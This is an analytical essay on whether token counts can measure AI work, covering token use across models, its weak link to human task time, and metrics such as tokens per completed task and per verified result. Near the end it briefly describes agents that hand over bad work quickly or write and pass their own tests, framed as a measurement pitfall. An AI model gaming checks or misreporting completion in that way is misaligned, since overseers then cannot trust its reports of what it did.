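Most of these models are now out of date. Developers have had good reason to shorten their models' reasoning, and some gaps have closed. In the *OckBench* tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro used 3.5 times as many tokens as GPT-5 Mini at medium effort, and both got about 40% right. One generation later, Gemini 3 Pro used 20,154 tokens and GPT-5.2 at high effort used 19,541, a difference of 3%. Gemini 3 Pro was more accurate.

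In 2025 Nous Research found that newer versions of DeepSeek's and Qwen's open models used more tokens than earlier ones, while closed models had generally come to use fewer with each new version. A comparison from September 2026 suggests that Qwen's models have continued to use more. *Physical Reasoning in Large Language Models is Shaped by Human Language* (2026) tested models on tasks that include ranking the different shapes a molecule can take. Qwen 3.8 27B wrote 8.6 million characters of reasoning, while Qwen 3.6 27B, a model of about the same size, wrote 2.09 million. The counts are in characters, so a change of tokenizer can't explain the fourfold increase.

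The most regular source of current token counts is Artificial Analysis, which runs each model through the same collection of tests, its Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports the average number of output tokens each model uses per task. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that Anthropic's newest model, at its maximum setting, generated 275 million output tokens in total on the index, 3.8 times the median of 72.8 million for comparable models. It also had the highest score of any model, 65 against a median of 40.

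Fable's extra tokens therefore seem to have improved its score. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) lists the models whose scores no other model matches with fewer output tokens per task. Almost all of them come from OpenAI, and Fable 5.2 is the only one from another company. OpenAI already had this lead in September, when GPT-6 Astra appeared and tied for first place in the separate index for coding agents while using the fewest tokens of any agent there, according to Artificial Analysis.

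These token totals are comparable only within one version of the index. In version 4.3, Artificial Analysis updated one set of agent tasks and added another, which would have changed a model's total even if the model behaved as before. GPT-6 Astra scored 53 on that version and about 57 in the November comparison, so the tests have presumably changed again.

Input tokens vary as well. In *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), a benchmark for agents, input tokens per scored run differed up to sevenfold between configurations (a model and its settings). GPT-6.1 Sol, the cheaper model, used slightly more input tokens than GPT-6 Astra did at maximum effort.

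On easy questions, the gaps between current models can be even larger. In the *Humanity's First Exam* tests, Gemini 4 Neon at its highest setting averaged about 48 times as many reasoning tokens as GPT-6.2 Astra, even when Astra reasoned more. From one generation to the next, the gaps have narrowed between some developers and widened between others, so a ratio measured in one year doesn't reliably predict the next year's.

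### The effect on a count of workers

Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million digital workers implies that one workday takes about 2.7 million tokens, a figure based mainly on GPT-5's token use in software tasks. On *OckBench*, DeepSeek V3.2 needed five times as many tokens as GPT-5.2 for the same tasks. If OpenAI had generated the same 19 trillion tokens a day with a model that needed five times as many tokens per task, a workday would take 13.6 million tokens and the estimate would fall to 1.4 million workers. With a model that needed a fifth as many, it would rise to 35 million.

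The opposite error occurs when the amount of work stays the same and the model changes. If a company had a model answer 100,000 questions a day, in the same mix that Chen and colleagues used, Claude Opus 4.6 would generate about 204 million reasoning tokens daily and Gemini 3 Flash about 1.76 billion. At 240,000 tokens per workday, the company would seem to have 850 digital workers with Opus and 7,300 with Gemini, although both models would answer the same questions.

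Part of this gap comes from differences in model size. A token from a small model takes less computation and usually costs less, but token totals don't adjust for either difference. Gemini 3 Flash used six times as many reasoning tokens as GPT-5.2, but its output price was less than a quarter of GPT-5.2's, so the final bills differed by only 22%.

A forecaster could measure the tokens in a workday separately for each model, as Epoch AI did for GPT-5. That would work for a company that uses one model at one setting for one kind of task. For a provider's worldwide total, the forecaster would also need to know how many tokens came from each model and what people used them for, because two models can use the same number of tokens on factual questions while one uses 40 times as many as the other on general knowledge. The forecaster would have to repeat the measurement with every release.

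## Whether tokens track the time a person would need

Even for one model at one setting, converting tokens into workdays works only if token use is related to the time a person would need. Epoch AI estimated a workday by multiplying GPT-5's token use on one-hour software tasks by eight. This estimate is right only if a task that takes a person twice as long also takes the model twice as many tokens. The relationship between tokens and human time is weak among short software repairs. It is stronger across tasks that range from minutes to days, though probably not proportional.

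### Time estimates for 500 software repairs

The most detailed test comes from *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, April 2026). It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems that people reported in open-source software projects. An agent receives the report and the project's code, and succeeds if its changes to the code pass a set of tests. Eight models attempted each problem four times, for a total of 16,000 runs. The models included GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and three versions of Claude Sonnet, and newer models have since replaced all eight. Every model ran in the same agent software, OpenHands, so differences in software can't explain the results.

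Experts estimated how long a professional developer would need for each problem, without timing anyone, and put it in one of four bands: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, or more than four hours. Only three problems were in the last band, so Bai and colleagues merged the top two bands into one group of over an hour.

Problems with longer time estimates used more tokens on average, but the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was only 0.32, where 1 means the longer problem always uses more tokens and 0 means there is no relationship. At 0.32, if two problems are in different time bands, the one with the longer estimate uses more tokens about two thirds of the time or slightly more. Of the problems rated under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average problem rated over an hour, and 11.1% of those rated over an hour used fewer than the average problem rated under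 15 minutes.

Those percentages are fairly small, so the estimates usually separate the quickest jobs from the slowest. But converting tokens into workers requires token counts to rise in proportion to the time a person would need, not just in the same order. If they rose in proportion to the estimates, every problem rated over an hour would use more than four times as many tokens as any problem rated under 15 minutes, and the two groups wouldn't overlap.

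Some of the mismatch may come from the estimates, which are coarse and could be wrong. Luck in individual runs is a less likely explanation, because Bai and colleagues averaged each problem's token count over four runs.

### Rereading, repetition and unsolved problems

Most of the tokens were input. On average, the agents used about 3,500 times as many tokens per problem as a model answering a single question about code, mainly because each step sends the earlier context to the model again. A person who opens a long file reads it once. If an agent opens a 20,000-token file at step 5 of a 30-step run, the file adds 500,000 tokens to the total, but opening it at step 25 adds only 100,000. The size of the files and the order in which the agent opens them can therefore affect the token count more than the difficulty of the repair does.

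Bai and colleagues ranked each model's four runs on a problem by cost and found that the agent reopened and re-edited the same files much more often in the costlier runs. For the models that used the most tokens, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2, about half of all file actions repeated an earlier action on the same file. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026) describes similar waste on smaller programming problems, where agents kept polishing solutions that had already passed every test. The agents could also use far more tokens when they had to write in a less common programming language.

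All eight models solved 230 of the 500 problems, and all eight failed on another 100. They generally used more tokens on the 100 they failed than on the 230 they solved. The difference was less than 500,000 tokens per problem for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, but about 2 million for Kimi K2. Bai and colleagues suggest that models can't reliably detect when a problem is too hard for them, so they keep searching, retrying and rereading.

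The correlation of 0.32 between human time and tokens covers all 500 problems, including those no model can solve. Those problems probably take people longer too, so part of the correlation may come from agents getting stuck on hard problems rather than doing more work on longer ones.

Failure seems to affect token use at least as much on larger jobs. *ProjDevBench* (2026) had agents build whole software projects, which took an average of 138 turns and 4.81 million tokens each. Projects that used more tokens tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.73). The size of a human-written solution, in files or lines of code, was only weakly related to the number of turns, though about 20 projects are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

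### The 30-fold and twofold spreads

Bai and colleagues' most quoted result is that runs on the same problem can differ by up to 30 times in total tokens. Their paper also reports that the run with the most tokens typically used about twice as many as the run with the fewest. The 500 problems and eight models give 4,000 sets of four runs. The largest ratio in any set is 30, and the average is about two.

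The twofold figure is the better guide to ordinary use. It implies that a run's token count typically differs from the model's average for that problem by something like 30%, similar to what Chen and colleagues found for GPT-5 Mini on competition mathematics. The 30-fold figure matters more to someone paying for a single run. Token counts also varied more on problems that used more tokens, so the longest jobs are the hardest to budget for.

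The costlier runs were not much more likely to succeed. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest of the four runs to the second cheapest, then levelled off. The project's website, *How Do Coding Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), says accuracy "degrades" at higher cost, while the paper's abstract says it "saturates". The wording may differ because accuracy levelled off when the researchers ranked runs by input tokens but declined when they ranked them by output tokens.

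This compares the same model on the same problem, so difficulty can't explain the pattern. But it doesn't show that using more tokens causes failure, because a run that starts badly often gets long as the agent tries to recover.

A larger token budget may still help on some problems. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) raised the token limit for six models and let them submit several answers. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of software problems, raising the limit from 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 percentage points. On the research-level problems of FrontierMath, raising it from 1 million to 10 million added 11.7 points, though the gain varied widely between models and the test had only 12 problems.

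### Models' predictions of their own token use

Models' own predictions were also a weak guide to how many tokens they would use. Bai and colleagues had each model inspect the code and run existing tests, then predict how many input and output tokens it would need for the repair. The highest correlation between predicted and actual tokens was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, which means its predictions accounted for about 15% of the variation. For input tokens, the highest was 0.38, for Kimi K2.

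All the models underestimated token counts, especially for input tokens, where predictions stayed low even when actual totals reached millions. The researchers had given the models a worked example of a prediction. When they retested two models without it, both did worse, and Sonnet 4.5's correlations fell to between 0.12 and 0.14.

Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4's predictions also cost more than twice as much as their repairs. GPT-5.2's predictions cost less than 6% as much as its repairs and were still moderately accurate.

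In *How are AI agents spending your tokens?* (Smith, 2026), Jiaxin Pei, one of the researchers, calls this "the fundamental bottleneck for result-based pricing for agents", since a company can't easily set a price for a result before it knows the cost. An agent can't know in advance which files it will have to open or how many of its repairs will fail, and both affect how much it rereads later.

Other methods may do better. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports that a small preliminary probe can predict how many tokens a new coding task will use. Newer models may also make different errors. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra to predict how long tasks would take them, and most of the predictions were too high. They tested running time rather than tokens, so we don't know whether these models would also overestimate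 their token use.

### Evidence that tokens do follow human time

On short puzzles, the length of a model's reasoning follows human effort quite closely. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* compares the length of models' chains of thought with the time people took to answer the same problems. Models reasoned longer on problems that took people longer, both within one type of problem and between types. MIT News reports that arithmetic took people and models the least effort and the ARC challenge took the most. In ARC, the solver has to infer a rule from pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid.

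These puzzles involve no files to reread and no failed repairs, so the tokens are nearly all reasoning. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) found that changing the reasoning effort of two open OpenAI models didn't affect how well their token counts matched human reaction times. But models generally use more tokens on the same problem at a higher setting. Token counts can therefore rank problems in order of human thinking time at every setting, even though the number of tokens per minute of that time changes.

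For longer work, the best evidence comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models. In *More compute, more capability*, it combined 211 of METR's software tasks with 78 of its own cybersecurity tasks. For each task, it took the successful run that used the fewest tokens, from any model, and compared those tokens with the time a skilled person would need. Tasks that take people longer did need more tokens, and the relationship was roughly a power law:

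tokens ∝ (human time)ᵇ

AISI estimated that the exponent b is between 0.7 and 1.0. If b is 1, a task that takes a person twice as long takes twice as many tokens, as the conversion into workers assumes. If b is 0.7, the longer task takes only about 1.6 times as many.

This is a much stronger link than Bai and colleagues found, but the two results are compatible. AISI's tasks cover a much wider range of lengths, so the trend is visible despite a lot of variation between tasks of similar length. In the same way, age predicts height well among all children but poorly among nine- and ten-year-olds.

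The link may also be weak on SWE-bench because many of its tasks are short. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed how 26 AI models performed on 228 tasks. Between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks were barely harder for the models, but outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Many SWE-bench problems are in or near the flat part. Nguyen and Fithian measured how often models succeed, not how many tokens they use, so this is only a possible explanation.

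### Why the exponent is uncertain

AISI's choice of the successful run with the fewest tokens makes sense for estimating the minimum a task requires, but a company's token total also includes ordinary runs and failures. The models behind the trend also vary with task length. On a five-minute task, the run with the fewest tokens could have come from any of up to 20 models, while on the longest tasks it could have come only from the newest. If newer models use fewer tokens for the same work, the trend would look flatter than it is for any single model.

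Some of AISI's other figures suggest a steeper rise. As an illustration, it writes that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week-long task. If tokens rose in proportion to time (an exponent of 1), an agent that used 5,000 tokens on a one-minute task would use 300,000 on an hour-long task and 12 million on a week-long (40-hour) task. Going from thousands to millions to billions would take an exponent well above 1.

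AISI's results for token budgets also point to a higher exponent. AISI estimated the length of cybersecurity task at which a model has an 80% chance of success. For the best models, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased that length from roughly 2 hours to 14. A limit 20 times as high therefore allowed tasks only seven times as long, which corresponds to an exponent of about 1.5. Many runs finish well below the limit, so this exponent describes the budget rather than the tokens used. The budget a model needs for reliable success may rise faster than the time a person would need, even if the number of tokens in the shortest successful run rises more slowly.

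The table gives the tokens for longer tasks as multiples of those for a one-hour task.

| Human time | Exponent 0.7 | Exponent 1.0 | Exponent 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 hours | 4.3 | 8 | 23 |
| 40 hours | 13 | 40 | 253 |

Epoch AI multiplies by eight, which assumes an exponent of 1, the middle column. If a workday is a single eight-hour job and the rest of the estimate stays the same, the 7 million digital workers become about 13 million with an exponent of 0.7 and 2.5 million with an exponent of 1.5. AISI counts both input and output tokens, while Epoch AI seems to count only output, so the exponent that applies to its estimate could be lower.

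Human times are uncertain as well. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most task times come from people who completed the tasks, while others are expert estimates. METR thinks its figures are probably longer than an expert would need, because the people it timed knew less about the code than someone who works with it daily. If an employee could do a "one-hour" task in 30 minutes, a workday would contain 16 such tasks instead of eight. A workday's tasks would then take twice as many tokens, and the estimated number of digital workers would halve.

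On open-ended work, even a single task has no fixed ratio of tokens to human time. METR (2026) describes people and agents with curves that relate the quality of a result to the money, time or tokens used. The ratio of agent tokens to human hours is the same at every level of quality only if one curve is the other stretched by a constant factor. METR thinks that for most tasks today, agents' curves flatten sooner. For example, an agent might match one hour of human work with 100,000 tokens but need 5 million to match eight hours on the same task, or 625,000 tokens per human hour.

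*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens and found evidence of this flattening. The solutions improved throughout, but beyond a certain point each tenfold increase in tokens helped less than the one before.

### When an average could still work

Token counts that correlate weakly with human time on single tasks can still be used to estimate the average human time over many tasks. A correlation of 0.32 would matter little if each task's token count were its human time multiplied by a fixed rate, plus random variation that cancels out over thousands of tasks.

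This works only if the average number of tokens per human hour is the same for short and long tasks, or if the forecaster knows how many of each there are. With an exponent of 0.7, an eight-hour job uses 54% as many tokens per human hour as a one-hour job. A company that moved all its agents from one-hour to eight-hour jobs could complete almost twice as much work, measured in human time, with the same token total, and a larger sample wouldn't correct for this.

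The tasks used to set the exchange rate between tokens and human time also have to resemble the tasks behind the token total, including in how often agents fail at them. If customers start giving agents harder problems, token use can rise because agents get stuck more often. The mix of models has to match too. Across all 500 SWE-bench problems, Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5, and a gap remained on the problems that every model solved.

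Large differences in how people use agents can persist even when averaged over many calls. In the JetBrains data, agents made roughly 1,300 calls per engineer per week, so random differences between calls should have largely cancelled out. Yet engineers' five-week totals differed 71-fold between the 90th and 10th percentiles, and the heaviest users were mostly the same people each week. Agarwal and colleagues could explain 38% of the variation between engineers from their output, role, team and earlier work, but only 13% of the variation from week to week. They had no estimates of human time, so their data don't directly test the conversion from tokens to human time.

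To compare one year with another, forecasters also need the number of tokens per hour of human work to stay stable. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models used fewer output tokens on tasks they could solve in four of six benchmarks, with no clear change in the other two. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026) separates two reasons why computing per task can rise. Models may be completing tasks that would take people longer, or they may be using more computing for the same amount of human work. Only the first means that AI is doing more work, but either would raise a company's token total.

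## Tokens per completed task

A company can tell heavier workloads from wordier models if it counts finished tasks as well as tokens. The measure is:

tokens per completed task = all tokens spent ÷ number of completed tasks

A completed task is one the AI hands over as done, whether or not anyone has checked it. The token count includes everything the models read and wrote for all the tasks, even in failed attempts.

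Measuring tokens per completed task keeps a wordy model from appearing to do more work. By raw token count, Gemini 3 Flash would appear to have done more than eight times the work of Claude Opus 4.6 on Chen and colleagues' questions, although both models answered the same ones.

A raw total can also fall because agents get less done. In *CarryOn*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested ways to shorten the history that an agent rereads, using 168 tasks that involve several everyday apps. They measured resources as an equal blend of tokens and calls to the model. With Google's Gemma 4 model, one method used about 12% fewer resources in total than an agent that kept its full history. But it completed 70 tasks instead of 90, so it used 13% more resources per success. The study counts tasks that pass the benchmark's test, which is stricter than counting tasks the agent hands over, but the arithmetic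 is the same.

Some test software explicitly records when an agent hands over its work. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a set of business assignments in which an agent has up to 500 turns and must end by calling one tool to submit its files or another to declare the task impossible. Counting the submissions gives the number of completed tasks before anyone judges the files.

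### Failed attempts

Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks that would each take a person an hour. It uses 100,000 tokens on each and completes six. In total, it has used 1 million tokens, or about 167,000 per completed task. The average for the six successful attempts alone would be only 100,000, because it leaves out the 400,000 tokens used on the other four.

The error carries over to a count of workers. At 167,000 tokens per completed task, a workday of eight tasks takes 1.33 million tokens, so 10 billion tokens a day amount to 7,500 workdays. At 100,000 tokens per task, they would amount to 12,500.

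Epoch AI doesn't specify whether its figure of 100,000 to 1 million tokens per one-hour task includes failed attempts. If the figure is an average per attempt and half of attempts fail, Epoch AI's software-based range of 2.4 million to 24 million digital workers falls to 1.2 million to 12 million.

Failed attempts often use more tokens than successful ones, which makes the correction larger:

tokens per completed task = s + f × (1 − p)/p

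Here p is the share of attempts that complete the task, s is the average number of tokens in a successful attempt, and f is the average in a failed one. In the example, s and f are both 100,000 and p is 0.6.

In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026) gave agents one fixed job in an online code repository, which included finding a reported problem, applying a supplied repair and submitting it for review. The median failed run used 181,806 input tokens, and the median completed run used 81,510. The following rates treat those medians as averages.

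| Share of attempts completed | Input tokens per completed task | Multiple of the completed-run figure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 102,000 | 1.2 |
| 60% | 203,000 | 2.5 |
| 30% | 506,000 | 6.2 |

The gap between failed and completed runs may partly reflect which agent programs failed most often, since the medians combine seven programs and five models. *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026) found a smaller gap in cost, with failed runs costing 1.27 times as much as successful ones but taking about four times as long.

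Alier Forment and colleagues calculate cost only over completed runs and report failures separately. They argue that a failed run has an unbounded cost per unit of delivered work, so an average of failed and successful runs describes neither. That is a good reason not to average per-run ratios, but dividing the tokens from all runs by the number of completed tasks gives a finite result as long as the agent completes at least one.

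Reporting failed runs separately also works, provided readers use both figures. Failures accounted for 12.9% of spending in the runs that used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to outside tools. Dividing the average cost of a completed run by 0.871 gives the full cost per completion, which is about 15% higher. Failures accounted for only 2.2% of spending in the runs that used ordinary command-line programs, so the correction there is negligible.

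A rate that includes failures still doesn't give the cost of retrying a particular task until it succeeds. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) defines that cost as the expected cost of one attempt divided by the probability that it succeeds. If every attempt has an independent 60% chance of success, a task needs 1.67 attempts on average. But failures tend to cluster on certain tasks. In Bai and colleagues' tests, all eight models failed on the same 100 of 500 software repairs. The cost of a pass is infinite for a problem that a model never solves. In the example, further attempts at the four unfinished tasks might complete none of them. The figure of 167,000 applies to a new batch only if the batch has a similar share of tasks that the agent can't complete.

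### Why tokens cancel out of finished work

To convert completed tasks into human-equivalent workers, a forecaster also needs to know how long each task would take a person. Let T be the tokens spent, C the number of completed tasks and h their average human time in hours. The completed tasks represent C × h human hours, so the exchange rate is T/(C × h) tokens per human hour. Dividing the tokens by that rate gives:

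human-equivalent hours = T ÷ [T/(C × h)] = C × h

The tokens cancel out, so the six completed tasks in the example represent six hours of human work whether the agent used 1 million tokens or 50 million. Changing the tokenizer or miscounting the tokens doesn't alter the result.

The central limitation of tokens per completed task is that calculating it requires knowing how many tasks the AI completed. That count and the time each task would take a human are enough to measure the work directly, including the work behind past growth in token use, such as the 56-fold rise in OpenAI's research department.

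Tokens matter only for projecting what a given computing capacity could do. If a company could generate K tokens a day, and a completed task takes r tokens, it could complete K/r tasks. Nothing cancels, because K describes future capacity and r comes from past work. With 10 billion tokens a day and 167,000 tokens per task, the projection is 60,000 one-hour tasks a day. It holds only if:

- the new tasks resemble the old ones in kind and length, and agents fail at them about as often;
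- the company keeps the same model, reasoning effort, agent software and token limits;
- K and r count the same kinds of token, and the hardware can produce K tokens a day while handling texts as long as those in the measured tasks;
- the company has 60,000 such tasks a day that agents can do in parallel; and
- the human times are right.

Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million digital workers is a projection of this kind, so the cancellation doesn't make it meaningless. But it applies a single range of rates, drawn from human thinking speed and software tasks, to everything AI can do. A company planning to run more of the same jobs on its own agents could meet these conditions much more easily.

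### Averages that disagree

Even with perfect records, the exchange rate, in tokens per human hour, depends on how the forecaster averages it. Suppose an agent completes two tasks, using 1 million tokens on one that would take a person 15 minutes and 2 million on one that would take four hours. The rates for the two tasks are 4 million and 0.5 million tokens per human hour, and their mean is 2.25 million. The pooled rate, which divides the total of 3 million tokens by the total of 4.25 human hours, is about 0.71 million.

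Averaging the inverse, human hours per million tokens, gives yet another answer.

| Method | Tokens per human hour | Workdays from 10 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the two rates | 2.25 million | 556 |
| Mean of hours per million tokens, converted back | 0.89 million | 1,406 |
| Total tokens ÷ total human hours | 0.71 million | 1,771 |

The pooled rate is right for a company that expects equal numbers of both tasks. The mean of the two rates gives the 15-minute task half the weight, although that task accounts for only 6% of the human time.

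Artificial Analysis has described its per-task figures in two ways. In June 2026 it announced that it would divide a model's total cost, time and output tokens on the Intelligence Index by the number of tasks (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Its *Benchmarking Methodology* instead defines cost per task as an average across benchmarks, weighted as they are in the index.

These methods can give very different results. Version 5.0.1 of the index has about 5,200 tasks, including 3,000 short factual questions and 91 of the business assignments with up to 500 turns. Each of these two sets has a weight of 15%. If each question took 2,000 tokens and each assignment took 1 million, dividing total tokens by total tasks across the two sets would give about 31,000 tokens per task, while weighting the sets equally would give 501,000.

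The June announcement also describes its figures as the average "to complete" a task, but they are averages over all tasks, including those the model got wrong. For a model that succeeds on half of them, tokens per success would be twice the reported figure.

### Measured rates for coding agents

The same company's Coding Agent Index gives these rates for current models. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* describes 322 tasks in three benchmarks, covering changes to real software, work in a command-line terminal and questions about existing code. Each agent attempts every task three times. The token figures include input, cached input, reasoning and output tokens, and each benchmark has equal weight.

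Artificial Analysis' *Claude Code vs. Codex* gives results for Claude Fable 5.2 in Anthropic's agent software and GPT-6.2 Astra in OpenAI's. The published token averages cover all attempts, including failures. The last column shows each average divided by the score, which approximates the number of tokens per success.

| Model and effort | Score | Tokens per task | Tokens per success, about |
|---|---|---|---|
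| Fable 5.2, low | 48 | 1.64 million | 3.4 million |
| Fable 5.2, medium | 53 | 1.9 million | 3.6 million |
| Fable 5.2, high | 58 | 5.12 million | 8.8 million |
| Fable 5.2, maximum | 56 | 24 million | 43 million |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, low | 36 | 0.55 million | 1.5 million |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, medium | 49 | 1.02 million | 2.1 million |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, high | 52 | 2.26 million | 4.3 million |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | 53 | 4.67 million | 8.8 million |

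The last column somewhat overestimates tokens per completed task. Agents also hand over work that fails the tests, and one benchmark awards a successful attempt between 70% and 100% of the points, so its score understates how many attempts succeeded.

Those corrections are small compared with the effect of reasoning effort. With 10 billion tokens a day, Fable would succeed on about 2,900 tasks at low effort and 230 at maximum, a 12-fold difference for one model on one set of tasks. It also scored slightly lower at maximum effort than at high effort.

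The average number of tokens per completed task can also be far lower than the number needed to complete one more task. Moving Fable from low to high effort adds 3.48 million tokens to every task and ten successes per hundred tasks, or about 35 million tokens for each additional success. That is four times the average at high effort. A company that used the average to plan for harder tasks would overestimate how many its hardware could complete.

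### Dependence on software and settings

A critic could conclude from these figures that tokens per completed task is as unstable as the token total. It also varies with the agent software. *GenericAgent* (2026) introduces an agent program and compares it with others on the benchmark SOP-Bench. Using the same model, MiniMax M2.7, GenericAgent got 90% right with 924,000 tokens, while another program, OpenClaw, got 95% right with 2.96 million, about three times as many tokens per success.

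In Alier Forment and colleagues' tests, the five agent programs that support MCP cost 5 to 28 times as much to run as the two simplest programs, even with no MCP tools attached. A small model running on the researchers' own hardware completed the job in every program they tried it with, but its cost varied 139-fold. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that on some benchmarks in HAL, a public leaderboard for agents, the most expensive run cost about a thousand times as much as the cheapest. The runs differed in model, agent software and token budget.

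Tokens per completed task varies with the model and the software. A token total can show that one program used more tokens than another, but not whether it did more work. Dividing by completed tasks shows which program was less efficient on those tasks. Because of the variation, no universal rate can convert the industry's tokens into work. A company can still measure its own agents and project from the result, as long as it measures again when it changes the model or the software.

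### Splitting tasks and leaving out hard ones

A company can lower its tokens per completed task without improving its agents by changing what it counts as a task. Suppose an eight-hour job takes 8 million tokens. If the company records it as 16 half-hour tasks, the figure falls from 8 million to 500,000. Units that vendors define themselves, such as Salesforce's work unit, have the same weakness.

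Weighting tasks by human time corrects the arithmetic, since the job takes 1 million tokens per human hour whether it is counted as one task or 16. But an agent might complete 14 of the 16 pieces and leave the job unusable, and fitting the pieces together may take more tokens. The company, or preferably someone with no stake in the result, therefore has to decide on the list of tasks before the agents start.

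Leaving out hard tasks has a similar effect. On SOP-Bench with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code got 85% of tasks right using 1.25 million tokens, and GenericAgent got 100% right using 2.08 million. Claude Code used about 30% fewer tokens per success, but a person would still have to do the remaining 15%. The failed tasks add tokens to the rate but no human hours to the count of workers. If the company stops giving those tasks to agents, their tokens are no longer counted either, and the rate improves.

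Epoch AI limits its claim to tasks that AI can already do, but that set grows with every new model. When agents begin to complete eight-hour jobs as well as one-hour jobs, average tokens per completed task will probably rise, and progress will look like declining efficiency. Reporting the completion rate for the full list of tasks, including those that no agent finishes, avoids this confusion. But this doesn't detect an agent that gets an excellent rate by handing over bad work quickly.

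### A fixed basket of tasks

Statisticians face a similar problem when they measure inflation. They choose a basket of goods, hold the quantities fixed, and compare its cost from year to year. For AI, the basket would be a fixed list of tasks with fixed weights, and the measure would be the number of tokens an agent needs to complete it. A company then couldn't lower the figure by splitting tasks or choosing easier ones.

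A model's results can change when the tasks do, even if the model stays the same. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort cost $3.26 per task on the Intelligence Index. Its *GPT-6 Astra* later listed a cost of $6.24 for the same model at the same effort and token prices, after the tasks in the index had changed. On the Coding Agent Index, the model's score fell from 62 to 53 and its cost per task rose from $7.09 to $7.63 after similar changes. That index went through eight versions between May and November, and Artificial Analysis advises readers in *Coding Agent Benchmarks* to compare agents only within the current set of tasks.

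Companies that test AI models replace tasks partly because strong models eventually pass nearly all of them. Tasks that every model passes can't rank models by ability, but they can still show how many tokens each model needs, so a basket of tasks for measuring token use could keep them longer.

When the tasks have to change, running one model on both the old basket and the new one can link the two. Suppose model A uses 100,000 tokens per task on the old basket and 150,000 on the new one. If model B uses 120,000 on the new basket, that is 80% as many as A, so its estimated figure for the old basket is 80,000. This assumes that the ratio between the two models is the same on both baskets, and Chen and colleagues' results suggest that it often isn't.

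A fixed basket also needs new measurements at regular intervals. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built price indices for AI models sold by the token. From January 2025 to July 2026, an index that followed each model's own price fell by 7% a year, while one that adjusted for capability fell by about 40% a year. Most of the capability-adjusted decline came from new models that cost about as much as the ones they surpassed.

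Zhu then tried to calculate a price per completed task by multiplying each model's price by the output tokens it used per task. The capability-adjusted price appeared to rise or fall depending on the method, but every estimate was compatible with no change. The results were inconclusive mainly because the token counts came from a single measurement in July or August 2026, which Zhu had to apply to all the earlier months. Zhu concludes that a price per task needs token counts measured every month.

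Even when the tasks are fixed, evaluators must decide whether to fix the settings too. *Best Practice* (2026), official guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, recommends always scoring outputs in the same way. It allows prompts and settings to differ between models when the aim is to find each model's best performance. The choice of settings can change how models rank on tokens per completed task. At maximum effort, Fable used about five times as many tokens per success as GPT-6.2 Astra, but at medium effort it matched Astra's best score with fewer than half as many tokens.

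### What a published rate should specify

A reader can reuse someone else's rate only if its publisher specifies:

- The model, its version and reasoning effort, and any other model that did part of the work. The Fable results above include a fallback model that can take over when Fable refuses a task on safety grounds.
- The agent software, its version and the tools available to the agent.
- The limits on tokens, turns, time and retries. Artificial Analysis repeats a coding attempt up to ten times after a provider's safety error, so a reader needs to know whether tokens from the blocked runs count.
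- The kinds of token in the total, and the tokenizer. *FilingLoop* (2026), a test of agents that review and correct company disclosures, specifies that input includes text read from and written to the cache and that output includes reasoning.
- The task set and its version, with the human time for each task and how anyone established it.
- What counts as completed, and what happens to runs that fail for outside reasons. Alier Forment and colleagues found that a wrongly written credential in one of their own configuration files had caused a failure. Before they fixed it and repeated the run, failures appeared to take over 40% of the spending on MCP runs, rather than 12.9%.
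- The number of attempts, the completion rate, the spread between runs and the method of averaging.
- The dates of the tests.

The Coding Agent Index meets most of these conditions, and its published scores and averages allow a rough estimate of tokens per success. But its methodology doesn't include how long the 322 tasks take humans, so a forecaster can use the index to compare agents but not to convert their tokens into workdays.

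## Tokens per verified result

An agent that hands over bad work quickly can have the lowest tokens per completed task in a company. It loses that advantage if the company counts only results that pass a check independent of the model:

tokens per verified result = (a + c) ÷ p

Here a is the average number of tokens in an attempt, c is the average number of tokens spent on checking per attempt, and p is the share of attempts that produce a passing result. A wrong answer lowers p as much as no answer does.

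A model's statement that it has finished doesn't count as a check, because it comes from the same process as the work. If an agent writes its own tests and passes them, it has completed the task, but nobody has verified the result. A second copy of the same model is only a weak check, since it may misread the task in the same way.

### A reversed ranking

Suppose model A spends 50,000 tokens per attempt, submits a result for every task and gets 20% of tasks right. Model B spends 150,000 tokens per attempt, submits results for 90% of tasks and gets 75% of all tasks right. The last row of the table assumes that checking each submitted result takes 20,000 tokens.

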